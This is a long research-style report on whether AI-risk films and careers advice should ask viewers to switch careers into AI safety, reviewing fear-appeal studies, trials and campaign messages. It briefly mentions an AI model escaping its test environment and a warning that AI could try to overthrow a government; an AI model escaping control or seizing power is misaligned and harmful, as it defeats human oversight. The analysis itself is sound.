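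A software engineer described contributing while keeping a full-time job. After struggling to write anything original about AI and animals, the engineer volunteered for a small research group in that area and was proud of the results. The engineer would take a large pay cut to do such work full time, but was discouraged by rejection from funded programmes, which better candidates had filled, and felt that winning a paid post would take too much effort. Another reader said that political action can do more good than a job in technical research and can be combined with any occupation.

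### The people these accounts miss

Everyone in the interview study was motivated enough to make a substantial effort, and several could afford to. Three said they could manage the cost of changing career but knew others who could not. The interviewees were therefore probably more confident and financially secure than an ordinary viewer. The study may also overstate how badly applicants fare, because an article about problems in hiring is more likely to attract people who have had such problems than people who found a job quickly.

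Seven of the professionals interviewed (39 per cent) found the effort unsustainable, but this is not a drop-out rate for the field, because the interviewers did not separate people who had completed the change from those still trying. The letters have a different bias, since they came mainly from the collector and colleagues, who had applied to enough programmes to build up a collection.

People inside the field mostly see others who succeeded in joining it. One reader of Marais remarked that staff at AI safety organisations judge how hard it is to find a job partly from their colleagues, all of whom found one. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly say that people already working on AI safety responded to early warnings of mortal danger, and may be unusual in doing so. A film-maker who asks colleagues whether a frightening film would inspire them to change career is therefore asking people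 who have already responded to similar warnings.

Training programmes could fill part of the gap by contacting rejected applicants a year later. An audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, announced on the EA Forum, found that none had published such a follow-up or any comparison group. These follow-ups would still miss viewers who never applied. If the nurse watched the film, glanced at the careers page and decided it was not for him, he would have received no rejection letter and had no reason to answer a call for interviews.

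## What controlled experiments show

An experiment could record how a viewer like the nurse reacts to a career request, even if he never applies for anything. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the same film with or without the request, then question everyone. If nearly everyone answers, the request is the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups.

No published experiment appears to have tested asking people to change careers into AI safety. The closest experiments test either how articles about AI risk change people's opinions or how people respond to requests to get vaccinated, act on climate change or work on behalf of animals.

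### Messages about AI risk

One of the closest experiments comes from Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it escaped human control. One covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the last moved from fear to hope.

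The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9 per cent gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI compared with the control group. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance.

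Roniger also asked participants how effective regulation would be, and thinks the hopeful article did well partly because its readers had more faith in regulation. This question measures response efficacy, but for an action a government would take. Someone may believe that an AI regulator would work and still see no way to help create one. The evidence for this explanation is also weaker than the evidence from comparing the articles, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the beliefs. Some people may have rated regulation as effective because they already liked it.

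The fearful and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months. Anyone can do either for free. Roniger tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and therefore advises caution about all these results. One reader pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles might explain the differences.

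Larger experiments have also found modest effects on what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

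Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent evidence that it does. They also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk. The 19 outcomes they list do not include self-efficacy or interest in an AI safety career.

Stories about individual people seem to cause more concern than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Every story increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it significantly more than those describing the scale of the problem. A film-maker could use this finding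 to make the first half of a film more alarming, but not to decide what to ask of the audience in the second half.

Other researchers have surveyed the same people before and after a message, without a control group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book behind the March film. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

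Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than most people. Answering the same question twice in one evening may also have shown people which answer the organisers hoped for. The survey did not ask whether anyone felt able to do something about the risk.

*Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* reports ten surveys of 50 people each, in which the average estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent after people saw a media item. In a pilot study by Wilson, a three-minute explainer about superintelligence made 52 per cent of readers at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks and 56 per cent at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts'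 concern rose only slightly when researchers gave them articles on AI safety, and that the rise could have been due to chance.

Campaigners also use dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then describing an AI model that escaped its test environment, and only then discussing future catastrophes. This order appealed to both liberals and conservatives, but the tests had no randomised comparison.

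These studies give good reason to think that a film can increase perceived threat. Perceived threat covers the first two rows of the earlier table of invented ratings for the nurse and the graduate, and the career request mainly affects the other three.

### Does fear work without efficacy?

Many more experiments have tested fear appeals about health. Three of the best-known meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such experiments, seem to conflict on what happens when a frightening message does nothing to convince people that they can act.

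These experiments usually measure effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If *d* is 0.3, about 62 per cent of the people who saw a message score higher than the average person who didn't see it.

In 2000, Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded that fear appeals "work only when accompanied by" efficacy messages. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that had varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction, with a *d* of 0.29. Messages with a statement about efficacy worked better, but those without one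 did not backfire.

The table shows the effects that Bigsby and Albarracín extracted from the three meta-analyses.

| Meta-analysis | What it compared or measured | Outcome | *d* | Studies or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Fear appeals with statements that the action works | Behaviour | 0.26 | 12 |
| Witte and Allen | Fear appeals with statements that people can do it | Behaviour | 0.25 | 11 |
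| Peters and colleagues | Strong fear appeals when both kinds of efficacy were high, against when either was low | Behaviour | 0.31 | 6 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Strong fear appeals with any efficacy statement, against weaker fear appeals | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | 0.43 | 92 |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether the message contained a reassuring statement, not whether the audience felt able to act. A tetanus poster may not mention how easy it is to get vaccinated, but most readers already know where to find a doctor. The experiments that Peters and colleagues selected deliberately varied efficacy, so their low-efficacy groups are a better guide to people like the nurse. They also measured behavior, which is a stricter test because a message can improve attitudes without getting anyone to a clinic.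 But there were only six studies, so one or two unusual results could greatly change the average.

Kok and colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, later argued that people had more confidence in frightening pictures on cigarette packets than the evidence justified. According to the summary in *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, they argued that a threat produces the desired behaviour only in people with high self-efficacy, which many studies of the pictures had not measured. Critics called the argument one-sided. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on it and notes that public bodies also disagree, with the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance thinking they don't work.

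No study on either side tested a request that most of the audience couldn't carry out. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire comes mainly from studies of actions such as getting vaccinated or using sunscreen, so it is only weak reassurance about a film that recommends a career in AI safety. The six stricter studies give more reason to worry about the nurse, but they don't show how large the effect on him would be.

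Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than something they must keep doing, such as exercise. The theory behind the finding is that doing something once takes less effort. People usually change career only once or twice in their lives, but each change takes a great deal of effort, so in that respect it is more like exercise than a vaccination. Signing up for a newsletter or booking a call fits the finding much better.

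In the same meta-analysis, Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions that terror management theory makes about messages that mention death, and found no support for any of them. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it to argue that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The finding casts some doubt on this popular explanation of why people ignore warnings about extinction. However, the 89 studies, out of 248, that used messages mentioning death mostly concerned one person's death from a familiar cause, and people may react differently to the extinction of humanity.

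Bigsby and Albarracín's later meta-analysis, which pooled 158 comparisons, separated the two kinds of efficacy information and found that only information about response efficacy helped. One likely reason is that most participants already knew they could choose a secure password, so telling them so changed nothing. People are much less sure that they could get a job in AI safety, so a message has more room to raise their confidence. But the messages in these experiments often raised confidence by describing the action as easy, which nobody can honestly say about a career change. A statement in a film that "the bar is high" would be what Bigsby and Albarracín call negative self-efficacy information.

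In controlled experiments, fear appeals were no less effective when the message cast doubt on whether the recommended action worked. This is mildly encouraging for film-makers who want to be candid about the limits of safety research, but it does not show what happens when a message makes viewers doubt their own ability to take the action.

### From intention to action

Most of these experiments ended soon after people read the message, so they mainly measured attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information or recommend vaccination to others. Only one study, by Sato and Takasaki, measured whether people got vaccinated. People who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination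 than people who saw a flipchart without one.

In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. They found that a medium-to-large change in intention led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Most of the behaviour in such experiments is within people's control. The gap between intention and behaviour is almost certainly wider for a career change, because someone who firmly intends to work in AI safety also needs an employer to hire them.

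Climate researchers have found that people respond much more readily to some requests than to others. In 2024, a team led by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu published an experiment that compared 11 methods of encouraging climate action in 63 countries. Some of the methods made people more willing to share information about climate change on social media, particularly a message designed to provoke negative emotions. None persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

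*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result from a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. American parents read AI-generated letters that described life after climate change. Personalised letters could increase emotional engagement but did little to increase action.

Sharing a video takes a few seconds, and the tree-planting task takes only several minutes. If an emotional message could not get people to do several minutes of work, a career change must need far more than the message. This is some reason to expect a film to be better at recruiting newsletter subscribers than employees. But the climate experiments measured average effects on the general public, so they could easily have missed a few people whose lives a message changed, and those are the people 80,000 Hours most wants to find.

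### Randomised trials of careers advice

Only one organisation in the wider movement seems to have tested careers advice by experiment. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, offered a one-hour advising call modelled partly on those of 80,000 Hours, and a nine-week online course. It randomly accepted about half the applicants for each service, sent the rest an apology, and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

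| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited to take part | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course |
| Finished | 62 | 42 |

The charity's analysis included everyone it had invited who gave usable answers, even those who never finished. This is the right approach because the most motivated people are the most likely to finish. People invited to a call did better on a measure of career-related behaviour, which included getting a new role, having several long conversations about their plans and changing how much they gave or volunteered. The share reporting each of these was about ten percentage points higher than in the control group, or about seven people out of 68. People invited to the course were more likely to have changed their career plans, mostly in small ways. Neither the call nor the course had much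 effect on attitudes.

These differences are less certain than they look. Many people did not answer the second survey, and more dropped out of the control groups than out of the groups that received a service. The comparison would understate the benefits of the service if disappointed applicants who had made no progress were the least likely to answer, but overstate them if those who had found a job elsewhere lost interest in the charity's emails. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

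The trials were also small, so the absence of a significant result does not show that the advice failed. A trial of 134 people is likely to detect an effect only if it is at least about 0.5 standard deviations, and a trial of 321 people only if it is at least about 0.3. An economist who had helped with the trials was not confident that either service had any effect.

The apology may have mattered too, because applicants in the control group were turned down as well as going without advice. If being turned down discourages people, as some of the applicants in the previous section suggested, part of the difference between the groups would be harm from the refusal rather than benefit from the call. Using a waiting list, so that everyone eventually received the service, would reduce this problem.

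Animal Advocacy Careers called the results tentative when it published them, but when advertising the next course it claimed "an unusually strong body of evidence" that the course helped people change plans and find relevant roles (Animal Advocacy Careers, 2022). That may be fair as a comparison with other online courses, since hardly any provider has run a randomised trial. But the claim omits that, in the reanalysis, the differences could not be distinguished from statistical noise. By its fifth anniversary the charity had filled 105 roles, though some of the people hired would have found those jobs without help.

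The trials apply to AI safety better than a sunscreen experiment does, because they concern demanding and selective career moves for a cause. They are a much better guide to 80,000 Hours' advising calls than to its films, because everyone in them had already applied for help, while the nurse had only watched a video. The four outcomes did not include self-efficacy, so the trials can't show whether participants who made no progress felt less able to help than before.

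### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

AI safety's own training programmes have published no evidence of this quality. The 2026 audit mentioned earlier, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, found no comparison group at any of 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and the Horizon Fellowship. Such programmes had together received at least $70 million. None of the 17 had defined its measures of success before a group of participants started. Two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each successful outcome.

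A count of graduates who found jobs does not measure a programme's effect if the programme selects people who were likely to find work anyway. In a MATS survey that 46 per cent of alumni answered, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field by another route. Even if a graduate could not have got the job without the programme, the employer might have hired someone equally good instead. The auditor argued that a placement adds to the field only if neither would have happened without the programme.

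The auditor proposed using applicants who narrowly missed a place as a comparison group. Selection is imprecise, so someone just below the cut-off is probably about as capable as someone just above it. Programmes already have the applicants' scores, and researchers could check public profiles to see who was working in AI safety 18 months later. Programmes would not have to turn away good candidates for the sake of the study.

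A MATS staff member raised several objections. The programme's main funder had done its own detailed evaluations but had not published them. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, so MATS could not easily assign fellows at random. Results would take 6 to 18 months, and AGI might be only a few years away. The auditor replied that the last two points were good arguments for studying past applicants, because that would not affect any current fellow.

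A harder objection to answer is that a comparison around the cut-off measures only the effect on the weakest people admitted. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good thought that its three best participants might achieve more than the other twelve put together, and the comparison would miss them. The auditor suspected that the strongest people were the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme might make the most difference for people near the cut-off. Both views are plausible, and the proposed study could not show which is right, but it would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

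A single programme could learn little on its own. MATS, for example, made 126 offers in its summer 2026 round and had a waiting list of 63. If 80 per cent of those with offers went on to work in AI safety, a study comparing the two groups would be likely to detect a difference only if the figure for the waiting list was about 60 per cent or lower. Some people on the waiting list would also have received places later, which would make a difference even harder to detect. Several programmes would need to pool their data, as the auditor suggested. In response to the audit, ML4Good published its own impact assessment and said it would aim to follow up a comparison group from its next cohort.

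### An experiment with four endings

None of this evidence replaces a direct test of the career request, which would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could recruit people from an online panel, show them the same film about AI risk, and randomly assign each person one of four endings of equal length.

| Ending | Content |
|---|---|
| No request | A summary of the film |
| Career request | Advice to learn more, build skills and look for a job in AI safety |
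| Career request with non-technical examples | The same advice, with a former ward manager, an accountant and a press officer who now work in the field |
| Tiered request | Different actions for people with different skills and time, from writing to a politician to changing career |

The computer should choose the ending only when the film reaches it. Everyone will have seen the same film up to that point, so people who leave earlier can't make the groups different. The researchers should also try to question people who leave during the ending, since they may be reacting to the request.

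After the film, participants would rate self-efficacy, response efficacy and collective efficacy separately. The self-efficacy questions would distinguish between getting a job in AI safety and helping in some other way. Participants would also say how frightened they were, whether they thought the film exaggerated, and what they intended to do. They could then follow real links to courses, vacancies and a tool for writing to politicians. Short surveys two weeks and a year later would measure how much of any change had lasted.

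The most important comparison for the nurse is between the career request and no request. If the request lowers his confidence, non-technical viewers who see it should rate their self-efficacy lower than those who see only a summary. If the examples help, the third group should do better than the second. The tiered request might raise general confidence most but reduce interest in careers, so the researchers must also record what technical viewers do.

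*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models talked to people using one of eight strategies, with a separate control group. One strategy was to give evidence that individual actions produce results. Another was to help people make an "if-then" plan for when and where they would act. Later versions of a film could end with either strategy, and testing the two endings separately would show whether viewers need more faith in the action or more help starting it.

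How many participants this needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small: the average person in one group would score higher than 54 per cent of people in the other. But it could matter for a film with millions of viewers. The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. With *d* at 0.1, the result is 1,568, or roughly 1,600 with a small allowance for unusable responses.

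| What the researchers want to detect | People per ending | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 between two endings | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| The same difference among technical and non-technical viewers separately | 3,200 (half technical) | 12,800 |
| A difference of 0.1 between how technical and non-technical viewers react | 6,400 (half technical) | 25,600 |
| A difference of 0.05 between two endings | 6,400 | 25,600 |

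The third row needs so many people because it compares two uncertain differences. If the career request raised technical viewers' confidence by 0.1 and lowered other viewers' by the same amount, the two effects would differ by 0.2, and 1,600 people per ending would be enough to detect that. The last row matters because of the gap between intention and behaviour. If behaviour changed by half as much as intention, an experiment large enough to detect a change of 0.1 in intention would probably miss the change in behaviour.

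The totals are for a study with one main comparison, chosen in advance. Testing three comparisons to the same overall standard would take about 2,100 people per ending instead of 1,600. Asking about self-efficacy both before and after the film would reduce the number needed, since researchers could adjust for each person's initial confidence. But it might alert people to the purpose of the study.

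Participants would have to watch long enough to care about the ending. Paying 12,800 people $12 an hour to watch a 10-minute version of the film and answer questions for 10 minutes would cost about $51,000, plus the panel's fees. That is close to what 80,000 Hours spent to make its AI 2027 film, excluding staff time, and a small fraction of its annual marketing budget. The researchers would need to recruit technical people deliberately, because a representative sample would contain too few.

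This experiment could not measure career changes because they are too rare. If one viewer in a thousand changed career after one ending and two in a thousand after another, detecting that difference reliably would take about 23,500 people per ending, followed for a year or more. Participants would also be paid to watch, unlike YouTube viewers, so the results would apply only to people who reach the end of the film.

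80,000 Hours could study ordinary viewers by randomly varying the web page its films link to. Half the visitors could see the existing three options, and half could see a tiered request. If 1 per cent of visitors to one version and 1.5 per cent to the other took some useful action, the organisation would need about 7,700 visitors to each version to detect the difference. A film with millions of views might supply them within weeks. The test would include people who looked at the page once and left, but not viewers who never clicked through to it.

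## How the request is combined with smaller ones

Nobody has published a comparison between asking only for a career change and also asking for smaller actions, but organisations already use both approaches. The choice depends partly on whether people outside the field have any influence. *how can average people contribute to ai safety*, an earlier post on the EA Forum, starts from a passage in which the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes most people as "acutely aware of AI but powerless". He writes that only employees of AI companies and some people in government and the military can affect what happens. If that is right, viewers who want to help have to join one of those groups, and a career change is the only request worth making.

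### Wiblin's argument for smaller actions

In November 2026, Wiblin argued the opposite in an essay for readers who feel powerless. The essay links those who can work on the problem full time to the 80,000 Hours careers hub. It offers everyone else a choice of seven projects, after explaining why such projects could matter.

According to Wiblin, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they do not yet consider the issue extremely important. Politicians fear public opinion, especially blame for a disaster they could have prevented. If AI risk became one of the country's top two or three priorities, the American government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, made in a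 handful of factories and housed in enormous buildings at known locations. China might then agree to a treaty. If it refused, the United States could try technical briefings on the risks, policy concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. Wiblin concludes that the general public could have an even larger effect than the AI companies.

This argument for response efficacy concerns what millions of people could do together, and Wiblin accepts that each person has only a modest effect. It also needs every step to work: conversations must make the issue more important to voters, voters must influence politicians, and American politicians must then restrain Chinese companies as well as American ones. Most Americans have little confidence in their government to regulate AI, so many readers will probably doubt the middle step even if they accept the others.

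In the invented ratings used earlier, the nurse was sure he could write to his political representative, but rated the letter's response efficacy at only 2 out of 7. Witte's formula would predict that he would act only if Wiblin persuaded him to raise that rating to 6.

The first project is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns. People decide which views are sensible partly by listening to those they trust, so Wiblin suggests sending information to acquaintances who are starting to worry, or explaining one's views in a group chat. The essay links to videos worth sending. The second project is to post repeatedly about AI on social media. Wiblin believes someone is paying for networks of fake accounts that make support for the AI race look widespread, and that journalists and policymakers are probably taken in. The third is to write to, phone and visit elected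 representatives, who take personal contact seriously when it takes a constituent some effort.

A technical background is not much of an advantage in these three projects. Wiblin points out that AI professionals can't correct the false impression on social media themselves, because there are too few of them and the aim is to show what ordinary people think. The nurse lacks most of what AI safety employers want, but he only needs to be a constituent to phone his representative.

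Wiblin's instruction, "Pick one and start this week", supports self-efficacy by letting readers choose a project that feels manageable. The deadline makes the project harder to put off. An early conversation that goes well would also give readers an experience of success, which Bandura considered the strongest source of confidence. But a nurse who has persuaded three colleagues may be no more confident about applying for a job in AI safety.

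The essay also has a different audience from the films. Wiblin says almost everyone can help, "especially the kinds of people reading this post". People who read an 80,000 Hours newsletter have probably thought more about AI than a typical YouTube viewer, who may never see the essay.

### Six messages compared

Campaign groups often leave careers out of their requests. PauseAI, which wants governments to work towards a pause in AI development, told visitors to a 2024 version of its *Take action* page that they were now among the few people aware of the risks. It invited them to join, protest, lobby their government and talk to people they knew. *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, a post by the pseudonymous Ben AI Safety (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, made a narrower request. It asked Californians to find a local group and phone their state representatives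 immediately.

The table compares these two messages and Wiblin's essay with what accompanied three films from AI in Context, the 80,000 Hours video channel.

| Message | Request | Intended audience | Cost | Could the nurse do it that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 film, July 2025 | Explore careers, jobs and courses; then email a representative or prepare one's household | Any viewer | From a minute to a change of career | The email, if he lives in the United States or Britain, but not a new job |
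| *If Anyone Builds It* film, March 2026 | Learn more, build skills, find a job in the field | Any viewer | From a few minutes to a change of career | He could start reading and subscribe to the newsletter |
| Film about OpenAI | Use an existing position, influence or professional skills | Staff of AI companies, people with public influence, members of many professions | Depends on the person's position | He could subscribe, and raise the subject at his hospital |
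| Wiblin's essay, November 2026 | Talk to people, post on social media, contact representatives | Readers who can't change jobs | Minutes or hours, and perhaps some awkward conversations | Yes |
| PauseAI's page, 2024 | Join, protest, lobby, talk to people | Anyone who has learned of the risks | From minutes to regular volunteering | Yes |
| Ben AI Safety's post, November 2026 | Join a local group and phone state representatives | Californians | From one phone call to months of organising | Yes, if he lives in California |

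80,000 Hours has gone back and forth on suggesting smaller actions alongside career change. In July 2025, it listed some below the careers links in the description of its first film. It left them off the page for the March 2026 film, three months after the video team had admitted it was unsure what viewers should do. Wiblin's essay then made them the main request for most people.

The messages also differ in whether they direct different readers to different actions. PauseAI gave everyone the same list. Wiblin first separates readers who can change jobs from those who can't, and 80,000 Hours does something similar with its three questions for viewers of the OpenAI film. This should keep easier options from displacing the career request, because a machine-learning graduate reaches the careers link first. But it works only if people judge their own suitability accurately. A hospital manager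 whom a safety organisation would hire may read that most people can't switch and assume she can't either.

Ben AI Safety's post makes the most definite argument for collective efficacy. On 18 November 2026, the California governor's office received recommendations that included limiting the use of AI to build its own successors and placing auditors inside AI companies. Ben AI Safety estimates that 23,552 calls, about one for every 1,700 Californians, would most likely be enough to turn the recommendations into law. The targets rise from 50 calls by 1 December to the full number by 1 May 2027. Callers therefore know how many others must take part and by when, while job applicants learn nothing about anyone else's efforts. But the total comes from a mathematical model, and stating it to five digits suggests far more certainty than such a model can give. Missing the early targets could also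 discourage people who have already called.

Even an easy request may draw only a small response. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest in San Francisco where the crowd would have fitted into a couple of train carriages, although protests are common in the city and hostility to AI companies is growing there.

### Narrower career requests

While Wiblin was offering alternatives to a career change, 80,000 Hours was making its career requests more specific. In its *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at the funder Coefficient Giving, asks for founders, saying that many of the organisations the field needs could get money but have nobody willing to build them. In another release that autumn, Wiblin asked staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their current role was their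 best opportunity to help. 80,000 Hours also published a guide to entering AI safety in three months, around the same time as a video about extinction that came with "two things you can do right now".

80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warns that AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. A viewer who accepts this warning has little reason to start a degree that would take years to finish.

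Some of the new requests blur the difference between a career and a smaller action. Holding AI companies to account is "a real job now", according to the title of another piece by Wiblin that 80,000 Hours released that autumn. Wiblin wants investigators, experts who can brief journalists and politicians, campaign organisers and social media specialists. The last two would be paid to do much of what Wiblin's essay asks people to do in their spare time. Someone who has already organised neighbours to phone their representatives might change careers by doing the same work for longer hours and a salary.

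*You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes doing political work full time. Ishual was a senior safety scientist in the research group of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, before taking charge of ControlAI's work in Canada. Between July 2025 and November 2026, Ishual personally briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 members of parliament and senators, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the campaign's statement. Because Ishual came from technical research, this case is better evidence that political work can attract capable researchers than that it is open to a nurse.

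Paid advocacy work is also scarce. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says that funders have given grassroots groups very little compared with other parts of the field. Gates used to organise grassroots campaigns full time, and the groups wrote most of their own entries in the round-up, so neither source is neutral. If Gates is right, these groups can use many more volunteers than they can afford to employ, so the nurse could join one this week and still have no prospect of a salary.

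### Career advice without an application

AI tools offer an easier solution to the shortage of human advisers. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours introduced AdvisorBot, an AI tool in its user portal that helped people prepare for calls, explore jobs and get careers advice. The organisation's newer AI adviser needs no application, and its website now has a "Start chatting" link beside the invitation to apply for a call.

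The adviser's developers did not need to give the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, a library of 80,000 Hours articles, because it had learned much of that material in training. They instruct it to search when details or recent events matter. The adviser helps users who want a job in animal welfare with that goal, but brings up AI safety when a user asks which problem to work on.

Anyone can already ask a chatbot for careers advice, but the developers think their main advantage is the time they have spent making the adviser's encouragement honest. They test it on invented users who correctly believe that a job is too much of a stretch for now, and check that it doesn't reassure them anyway. This matters for self-efficacy because a film gives its whole audience the same message, while the adviser can encourage the graduate and warn the nurse. However, one of the developers has seen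 the adviser give poorly calibrated answers, and recommends discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

The service removes the limit on access to advice. The nurse, whom the human advisers might well turn down, can describe his experience and family commitments after a night shift and ask which jobs are realistic. But the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose 300 people are thinking of applying for one post and the adviser persuades 100 unsuitable ones not to. Those 100 save the time they would have spent applying, and the average chance for everyone else rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 200. If the adviser instead encouraged another 300 people to apply, the average chance would fall to 1 in 600.

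An AI adviser also can't vouch for a candidate it has never worked with, and employers in the field rely heavily on trusted colleagues' recommendations. Its developers encourage users to join the headhunters' database, which could lead to an introduction. One reader suggested also using users' conversations with the AI to decide who gets a call with a human adviser. That might help people whose strengths don't show on a short form.

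Some viewers may be put off by the choice of model. They will have just watched a film about the danger from companies like Anthropic, and the first source of help is one of Anthropic's products.

The same kind of conversation could also produce a tiered request tailored to each person, ending in a job application for a graduate and a letter to a politician for a nurse. So far the developers present it as a careers tool.

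### One request or several

A single career request is easy to understand and gives the film-maker one result to measure. It also fits the belief that a few unusual people do most of the good, although the only evidence so far that films can reach those people is a handful of anecdotes.

A little evidence supports keeping a message to one request, but it comes from the easiest kind of action. The YouTube video made solely to generate emails to politicians did much better than the more expensive film that promoted the same tool, though the two differed in many other ways. An organisation that wants both emails and career changes might do better with a separate video for each than with both requests at the end of one film.

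The case for a tiered request is strongest for people like the nurse, for whom a career change is unrealistic. Smaller options let him turn it down and still help. The email video shows that many viewers will take a very easy action, but it does not show that offering one makes them feel better about the career request or less inclined to avoid the subject.

The main objection to including smaller requests is that capable people may also choose the easier action instead of changing careers. A software engineer with a demanding job might write to a politician, feel she had done her share and never look at the careers page. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Marais, one counterexample, decided to enter the field after watching the AI 2027 film, whose description included both careers links and smaller actions.

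If smaller actions divert people from changing careers, the harm depends on what those actions achieve and what they lead to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people watch a film. If it ends by asking them only to change careers, 100 of them start a career search. If it also suggests smaller actions, only 80 start a search, but another 20,000 people write to a politician. The second ending produces 20 fewer searches and 20,000 more letters, so it does more good if 1,000 letters are worth more than one career search.

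Some letter-writers may also start a career search later. If a share *r* of them do, then

total searches with the tiered ending = 80 + 20,000 × *r*

If *r* is one in a thousand, the total is 100, and the tiered ending loses nothing even if the letters have no effect. It is unknown whether the real share is higher or lower.

The 20 lost searches also differ in importance. An employer who never hears from a typical applicant will often hire someone nearly as good. But if one of the 20 people would have been among the few who do most of the good, that loss could outweigh everything else in the calculation. People who favour a single request therefore need to show that an easy alternative diverts exceptional people in particular. Exceptional people may be the hardest to divert because they tend to be unusually determined, but they may also already have the most demanding jobs.

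Wiblin suggests that a small action such as speaking up may also lead someone else, directly or indirectly, to take a full-time role. The nurse might send a film to a niece who is finishing a degree in computer science. On this view, people who can't change career can still pass the request on to someone who can, and they know far better than a film-maker which of their relatives and colleagues might be suited to it. Wiblin gives no figures for how often this happens. A film-maker could easily test the idea by asking viewers to send the careers page to one suitable person and counting how many recipients open it.

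Political requests also raise a legal question for 80,000 Hours, a British charity. When it advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer in autumn 2026, it said that some of its most ambitious plans depended on legal questions it could not yet answer quickly, including how much policy-related work a charity like itself can do.
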